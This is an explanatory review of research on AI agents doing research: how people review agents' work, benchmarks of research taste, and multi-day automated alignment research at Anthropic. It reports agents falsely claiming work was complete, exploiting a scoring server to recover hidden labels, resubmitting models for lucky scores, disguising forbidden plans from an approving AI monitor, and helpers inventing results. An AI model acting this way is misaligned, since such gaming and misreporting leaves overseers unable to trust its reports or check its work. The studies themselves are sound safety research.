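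Greenblatt's post describes his own experience, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It is consistent with the false claims of completion that Li and colleagues recorded on long computing tasks, and with the empty stand-ins in the Bun port. One plausible cause is that training may reward a false claim when a person or model judges the work partly from the agent's description, whereas the claim gets no reward when a program checks the result. Reviewers can guard against this by examining the work before they read the description. Sumner's reviewing agents never saw the writer's reasoning.

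### Which decisions need a person's check?

Reading everything is often impractical. The Bun port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take one person about 50 weeks to read at 500 lines an hour and 40 hours a week. That is a third of the labour Sumner thinks the port would have taken by hand. He read a lot of the code himself and also checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions. A person reviewing a project of this size needs some way to find the decisions that matter most.

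In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models can find the decisions in an agent's work that the user should check. One part of their benchmark, FeedbackTrace, uses 100 real programming sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. For example, an agent might delete saved data during a clean-up when the user wanted to keep it. A monitoring model sees the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision and point to the evidence. The researchers used the user's later feedback to help write the answer key.

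Given the plain record of a session, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. When Sun and colleagues used a program to sort each record by task into requests, actions and responses, all eight models found the evidence more often, by about six percentage points on average.

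The models might do better with more thinking, since Sun and colleagues ran them with little or no extended reasoning. But even the longest group of sessions had a median length of only about 86,000 tokens, while the agents in the multi-day Bun port wrote 690 million. FeedbackTrace also can't measure how often agents make decisions that need checking, because each session contains exactly one by design. A decision whose harm appears only months later would probably never enter such a benchmark, because no user would have objected during the session.

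Another part of the benchmark, SilentSwap, concerns faults that tests miss. Sun and colleagues changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 programs without causing any existing test to fail. For example, a change might replace exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of their meaning, so that an evaluation score no longer measures the same thing. The 500 changes show that a program can contradict its own documentation and still pass all its tests. They don't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers chose behaviours that the tests were likely to miss. None of the models scored above 0.51 out of 1 at locating the changed code with plain access to the program, or above 0.61 with the evidence organised for them.

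Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's Codex agent and tried it on five research tasks. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. In one task, a check of the connection to an outside service had passed only because the software reused an old saved response. In another, an apparent improvement came from training on data derived from the validation set. Five selected cases can't establish a success rate, but a user could easily miss these problems in a report that lists passed checks and a better score.

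### From more code to more users

The wait for feedback can continue after a project is accepted. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, distinguish work that is finished when the agent delivers it from work that stays open because other people must still assess it or later events may require changes. A new product is clearly the second kind.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that the measured benefit of AI shrank between writing code and reaching users. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would have taken more than twice as much coding activity as before. The typical gap may be smaller, because 180% is the top of a range.

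Several explanations are possible. Developers may be using AI for many small changes that don't justify a release, or they may be producing code faster than they can review it. Downloads may take longer to rise, or they may depend mainly on how much software people want, which faster coding doesn't change. Whatever the cause, a product's owner who judged new customers by coding activity would have greatly overestimated what the agents had achieved.

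## Can people or AI models tell which research is worth doing before it is done?

A laboratory rarely finds out what its rejected research directions would have produced, so it needs someone who can choose well in advance. Researchers call this skill research taste, and since 2025 several groups have tried to measure it in people and AI models. Some report that the best systems beat experts, while others find that models do little better than guessing. Much of the conflict arises because the groups measured different skills and defined a good choice differently.

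### What research taste consists of

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another. Suppose a laboratory worries that its AI models behave better when a request looks like a test. Choosing the problem means deciding whether to work on this or have the same people study how models leak private data. Designing the experiment means finding a comparison that could prove the worry wrong, such as the same request with and without signs of a test. Interpreting the result means deciding whether a three-point difference reflects the model's behaviour or chance variation in one run.

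Measuring research taste also requires a standard for what counts as a right choice. The quickest standard is what experienced researchers prefer, but they may share a mistake. The result of carrying out an idea is harder to dispute, but it exists only for ideas that somebody tried. A third standard is the later literature, which shows which problems and methods a whole field went on to pursue, including those it pursued because they were fashionable.

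### Do models prefer the proposals that experts prefer?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which research proposals AI safety experts would prefer. It started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated those proposals, then wrote new proposals to address them. One question was how to anticipate attacks that hand-written tests of a monitoring system would miss. One proposal was to measure whether an AI model attacks the system better after seeing the system's side effects, such as delays. The final collection had three proposals for each of 45 questions.

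Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them independently scored each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers from different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. The 68% comes from just 65 comparisons, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

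Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both of these problems, but in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Someone would have to run the experiment to settle a difference in expectations, and even that might not settle a difference in how they weigh those criteria.

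The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident of their preference after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. To estimate how often another expert would agree, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score at random from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then checked which proposal scored higher. This matched the original preference 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Neither figure describes a typical choice between proposals, because the benchmark leaves out close calls. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences, so the models partly had to predict that person's taste.

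Of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. With only 92 pairs, the error bars are about ten points either way. If all 19 models guessed at random, the top score would also be about 60% on average. The ranking had little to do with general ability, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% and the much more capable Claude Opus 5 scored 51%.

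Some results suggest that Fable 5 wasn't merely lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 60% and 69% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. On those pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

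Some models also did better when they were given examples of the researchers' past judgements. The score of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 59% to 66%. But the models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to learn which techniques each researcher liked. This helps a model predict that researcher's judgements, but doesn't improve its own judgement of research.

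### Can anyone predict which idea will work?

Matching experts' preferences is most useful if experts can foresee what will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. The task was to predict which method had won on more benchmarks. Both methods in a pair had the same goal, so this tests the choice of approach but not of problem.

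Twenty-five researchers made predictions on a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, judging topics they knew and spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 pairs, or 49%. Choosing the most accurate researcher for each topic after seeing the answers gave only 60%. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, not far above the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

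Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with a search for related papers. The system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64%), seven more than the experts, though that lead could plausibly be chance. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time, which is too often to be luck.

GPT-4.1 without this training scored about 52%. That may understate its ability, because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. Guessing at random in each order would score 25% under this rule.

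Published papers mostly report methods that worked, so the system could also have learned what a successful paper's method looks like. Wen and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts. The system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas didn't mislead it, although it slightly favoured longer ideas. They then tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each compared with an existing method, and it correctly predicted which would do better in 21 cases, or 64%. Random guessing would score at least that high about 8% of the time, and always choosing the existing method might also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

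The unpublished ideas came from a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, who compared ideas from a language model with ideas from language-processing researchers. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), expert reviewers who didn't know the source of the ideas rated the model's as more novel. In a follow-up, researchers carried out ideas from the study, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and the model's advantage disappeared, though *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it more cautiously as having narrowed. Either way, reviewers' ratings of an idea on paper poorly predicted their ratings of the finished work.

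### Letting models learn from experiments

Much of a researcher's work is running an experiment, learning from it and planning the next one, and choosing between written ideas leaves this out. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests this cycle on problems it supplies. It covers designing experiments and interpreting results, and its standard is the score a Researcher actually achieves.

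Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they describe an example that isn't one of the eight. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million for training a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts new text. Each language counts equally, although the collection has 12 million tokens of Zulu and 1.47 billion of Chinese. The Researcher has to decide how to filter the text and how often to repeat the scarce languages.

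To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents. The Researcher, either the model being tested or a human expert, decides what to try and describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers without suggesting what to do next. If the Researcher leaves out an important decision, the Coder sends the description back instead of making the decision itself. Other AI models check the messages in both directions.

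Each Researcher can use one H100, a processor for AI work, for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period. After each submission it sees a score on validation data, which it can use to plan the next experiment. The final result comes from separate test data whose scores it never sees.

The models were compared with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature, then worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

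### How the compute multiplier works

TasteVal's main measure, the compute multiplier, is

expert's hours to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score.

Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. It counts the full 40 hours for the attempt that finished with that score, and only the hours needed to first reach it for the other attempt.

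Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. A model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2, because it matched the expert in half the time. Another model finishes at 0.6, a score the expert reached after 4 hours, so its multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1.

Jaffe and Sherburn average multipliers across attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 1 average 2. Once a model passes the expert's final score, further improvement doesn't raise its multiplier, and the measure doesn't distinguish among models below the expert's first score. To reduce this problem, they compare some models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5 and convert the result to the expert scale.

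A multiplier of 2 means reaching the score in half the time on the same processor. It doesn't mean that half as many processors could do the work in the original time, because running experiments one after another gives the Researcher more chances to learn from earlier results.

### What the models achieved

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. But the comparison was demanding for the model, since it set the model's average over six attempts per task against the best human attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

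Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when the roles were separate and 0.80 when it did both jobs itself.

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The models' final scores, measured on a scale where a simple baseline is 0 and the expert is 1, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

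The two trends can differ because progress within an attempt slows down. Suppose an expert's score after *h* hours is (h/40)^0.2, and a model's score is 15% higher at every point. The model then reaches the expert's final, 40-hour score after about 20 hours, so a 15% higher score becomes a multiplier of 2. If experts' progress levels off late in their attempts, steady improvement in models' scores could make the multiplier rise faster as models approach the expert level. This might explain part of the change in December 2025. The multiplier measures how much computing time a better Researcher saves, but it exaggerates how much better the resulting work is.

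None of the models won by inventing a method. Claude Fable 5 labelled 540 of the models' final submissions by comparing them with existing literature. Most used a standard recipe or combined known methods, some changed part of a known method, and none contained a new component. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found no new components either. The human experts didn't invent anything under the same conditions. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for inventing a method to be worthwhile.

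The models were also weaker at interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, although its estimated multiplier was above the expert baseline's.

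A separate test on 1,173 experiments measured how well models could predict a score. The best forecasts were about halfway in accuracy between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. Forecasts had improved slowly since GPT-4 Turbo, and on the current trend models would not close 90% of the gap until 2030. A model can therefore need less experimental time than an expert even if it can't accurately predict the result of each experiment.

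### What happens without the scoring rule

Real research rarely comes with a score that shows whether an experiment helped. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which they told the Researcher that a hidden score existed, but not how the program calculated it. They also removed the Researcher's access to the validation data and scores.

| Model | Multiplier with scoring | Multiplier without it | Share kept | 95% interval for share |
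|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% | 19% to 104% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% | 13% to 110% |

The multiplier roughly halved, but both intervals include 100%, so four tasks aren't enough to establish a drop. The experts had worked with the scoring rule, so the table doesn't show how the models would compare with people who worked without it.

Without a ready-made score, choosing a substitute measure is part of designing the research. Both models almost always built one. Opus 5 often collected public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and its measure often predicted the real score poorly.

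Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. This raised from 51% to 88% the estimated chance that improvements in taste alone could keep accelerating AI research. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves as quickly as the skills TasteVal does measure.

### When agents choose their own questions

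Kanke let agents decide what to investigate. Six AI models received seven recent papers on language processing, and each model worked both alone and as a team of copies. For each paper, an agent proposed five small experiments, set a passing threshold for each, estimated the chance that the result would pass, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue.

Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so Kanke could compare an agent's choice with the options it had rejected. Three AI models audited the results, and other models checked for earlier work. Together they judged 194 experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

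The experiment the agent ranked highest was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But this was only 3 percentage points better than choosing the experiment the agent wrote first (95% interval −8 to 15), so the study doesn't show that ranking the experiments helped. The agent's top-ranked experiment was also the one it wrote first in 47% of cases. Agents tended to start with obvious ideas. Models' lists of obvious follow-ups included 61% of the experiments written first and 35% of those written fifth.

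The agents' forecasts were somewhat better than always predicting the average success rate on the other papers, with a Brier score of 0.192 compared with 0.240 (lower is better). A fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments. Searching the literature and planning the experiment gave the agents no measurable advantage in predicting the result.

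Passing the threshold was also a rough measure of success. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors did more harm than random errors of the same size, and the AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and their experiments passed, but the fourth had required 8 and its experiment failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still provided useful evidence, usually against their hypotheses.

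All these judgements of value came from AI models, and no people did the same task for comparison. The auditors also knew the results and tended to prefer experiments that had passed. The "most valued" experiment may therefore be the one that gave a clear result rather than the one most worth trying beforehand.

### Comparing proposals with later papers

In a November 2026 study, Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents access to papers published before 2026 in four fields, including code generation and automated research. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers judged against papers published from January to August 2026.

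The researchers compared the sources and ideas in proposals with those in published papers. For sources, they divided the number of papers cited by both documents by the number cited by at least one of them. If a proposal cited 30 papers, a published paper cited 40 and they had 10 in common, the result was 10/60, or 17%. For ideas, an AI model checked whether the documents shared a type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rare matches counted for more.

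Researchers don't all work on the same thing, so Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another to set a human baseline. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline on sources and 18% on ideas. Both people and agents matched problems more often than approaches. In machine learning systems, 28% of the human papers shared a problem with a similar paper and 4% shared an approach, while agents using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched at most about 2% of the papers' problems and 0.2% of their approaches. Having the agents write up to 17 times as many proposals helped only a little.

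A proposal could fail to match any 2026 paper because it was better than what people were doing. To check, 11 reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them agents' proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told the source of each. The proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the papers averaged 71. The gap was larger for proposals whose ideas didn't appear in any 2026 paper, which suggests that most of these weren't overlooked opportunities. But the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so their opinion of AI may have affected the ratings.

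A model that matches more human ideas doesn't necessarily write better proposals. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most but received the lowest ratings. In 1880, plans to detect the luminiferous aether would have scored well on a similar test, because physicists went on to publish such work. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, so the 18% is weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 would do.

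### Why the results differ

The amount of feedback before the final choice is one important difference.

| Study | What the model chooses | Standard | Feedback on its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two proposals | Experts' preferences | None |
| Wen and colleagues | The better of two methods | Published or measured results | None |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A series of experiments on a set problem | Final score | After each scored experiment |
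| Kanke | Questions, experiments and their ranking | Results and AI auditors | None before ranking |
| Zhong and colleagues | Problems and approaches | Later papers and experts' ratings | None |

Of these tests, only TasteVal lets the model discover that an idea was bad and try another. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, so good taste there includes learning quickly from mistakes. A researcher with slow feedback would have far fewer chances to do this. Opus 5.5's result is therefore good evidence about research with quick scores, but weak evidence about choosing a direction whose value becomes clear years later.

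The choice of question matters too. In TasteVal, the task sets the goal, so every improvement in the score is useful by definition. Many of Kanke's agents designed sound experiments whose answers hardly mattered. The system that Wen and colleagues trained also had a fixed goal, along with thousands of past examples of what had worked, but researchers choosing between new problems have neither a fixed goal nor such examples.

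A model's rate of agreement with experts can also be higher or lower than its accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and experts make independent mistakes. For two experts to agree 77% of the time, each would have to be right about 87% of the time. A model that always chose correctly would then agree with an expert only about 87% of the time. Even the 53% agreement before discussion would be consistent with each expert being right about 62% of the time.

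But experts who share the same mistakes can agree 77% of the time and still do no better than chance at picking the better proposal. To find out whether their choices are right, someone would have to carry out both the preferred and the rejected proposals. In the follow-up to the study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, carrying out each idea took about 103 hours.

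## What has happened when AI agents carried out research over several days?

AI agents can now carry out research ideas themselves, often for a few dollars an hour, so a laboratory can try far more ideas than its staff have time for. The results so far depend heavily on whether a program can score the work. In two studies at Anthropic, agents with a score to improve did better than human researchers. Agents without a score have managed the engineering but written poor papers.

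### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given AI agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The problem simulates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, represents the people and labels training examples, getting some of them wrong. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that makes the student much better than the teacher.

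The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is what the student scores after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the wrong labels did no harm. With a teacher that is right 60% of the time, a student that reaches 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

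In the main task of Wen and colleagues' study, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. The study calls them automated alignment researchers, meaning AI agents that propose, run and interpret alignment experiments. The agents ran for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

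The two people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and ran experiments in parallel around the clock. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the agents were better researchers hour for hour.

Each agent started with a different but vague direction, such as reweighting the training data, and could read the others' findings on a shared forum. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human PGR. Giving them detailed ideas written in advance worked much worse. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed after the agents had committed time to them.

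Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible here because each training run took less than two hours and was scored immediately.

### How the agents exploited the score

The agents couldn't see the correct labels for the test examples, but they could send their predictions to a separate server as often as they liked and get back the PGR. Some worked out the labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Others trained the same method with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

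The maths and coding tasks were easier to exploit. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, a model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, but agents ran the program against tests instead.

Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacks on maths and coding. But unlimited attempts at the same test raise even a legitimate method's score, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

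Testing the methods on data the agents never used is a better check. The researchers applied two methods the agents had found on the chat task to maths and coding, changing the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding. The agents had therefore found methods that could work beyond the chat task, though how well they worked there depended on the method.

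The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the strong model's leanings to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, then trains on corrected labels. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but its PGR on the chat task is 0.78 in the research post, so the trial apparently didn't test the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet's leanings on this data were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that their way of asking for them was too simple. One failed trial isn't enough to tell whether such methods work on larger models.

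### Ten alignment failures with several tests each

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described a broader study with stronger protections. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

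The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The overall result was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so neglecting one benchmark lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. A method that leaves any benchmark at its baseline gets zero.

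The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held when the researchers used the agents' methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also produced methods that barely helped, on average, on related tests.

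Chen and colleagues then ran automated audits with a tool called Petri, in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested, and an AI judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The agents' methods improved the audit scores for almost every failure. But for the two failures where the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking, methods well below the top already gave most of the improvement.

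| Model | Deception audit (lower is safer) | Prompt-injection audit (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the top-ranked method was no safer in the audit than one near the middle of the ranking. This would be expected under Goodhart's law if the agents spent the later part of the search fitting quirks of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains stop or just continue slowly.

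### What the checks caught and missed

A model can look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 12 agents tried to reduce ten failures together, using audit scores as their target. The highest-scoring submission got 48 out of 100, but it failed the researchers' checks because it refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted submission scored 21.6, and every submission between the two failed the same check. Without that check, the search would have selected a less helpful model, and the reported progress would have been more than twice as large.

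The main study's checks on general ability were looser. They rejected a method only if the model's score fell clearly below its starting point, which usually took a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. The winning method for each of the ten failures lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, but all of them passed. For five of the failures, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, which a user might well notice.

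Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI model that approved proposals. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% counts only what another AI model detected, so the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

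In an early test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. But the agent was working directly to improve the score on that audit, which covered only ten failures, so the model trained on its data could differ a lot from the released one in other ways.

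All of this work had fast feedback. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. Progress on those failures could then be much slower.

### Did the agents beat experienced researchers?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and they covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

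The human researchers had no chance to see results and revise their ideas. This was a serious disadvantage because the score drops to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied mainly on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

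The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. This effect probably can't explain the whole lead. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed about 10%. Still, the study compares a long search with a single attempt, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

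A second experiment gives better evidence about whether humans or agents should choose the starting idea. The researchers ran 30 teams of agents that began with a human idea and 30 that chose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. A good first idea seems to matter little when agents can test and replace it within the hour. These experiments are weaker evidence about research in which testing the first idea uses up most of the budget.

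### Six days without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no score to improve. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent gets the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and that paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

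The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether changes to a model's parameters could separate and control its personality traits. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Detecting this is hard because the correct answers for the new data aren't available.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, rented processors and access to the web. The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the second 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

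The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The researchers who wrote the two papers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

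The problems began when tests of those hypotheses gave poor results. In the personality project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches on small or artificial tests and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage for detecting the problem, rather than improving the tests or looking for a new approach. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

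Feedback didn't get the agents out of these dead ends. Each could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, and over 15 rounds of revision the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human graders found, such as hand-picked data, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

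An agent can learn from a PGR score within hours whether a change helped, but from a bad review it learns only that the work isn't good enough and still has to decide what to do instead. Jaffe and Sherburn's test with a hidden scoring rule also suggests that the lack of a score matters, although its four tasks couldn't establish how much.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and saw the agents drop attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. In five cases an agent's helper invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

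Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI reviewer like theirs, which consistently rejected both papers, could be used to train better research agents, but they point out that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Someone would have to test the AI reviewer on good papers too.

### What two cases can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents produced an acceptable paper half the time, both papers would fail in 25% of two-paper studies. At the usual 5% level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%.

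The grades also lack a human comparison, because nobody gave another team of researchers the same question, budget and six days. Many good researchers would presumably fail to write a top conference paper in that time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, which could have affected how they designed the study or read the records.

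The detailed record of what went wrong is stronger evidence than the grades, because an agent that stops exploring after five hours of a planned 42 has made a mistake whatever the grader thinks of AI. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset with the right kind of change in it. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, again ran experiments that were too small, and made no new contribution, so the problems weren't limited to one model or one piece of software.

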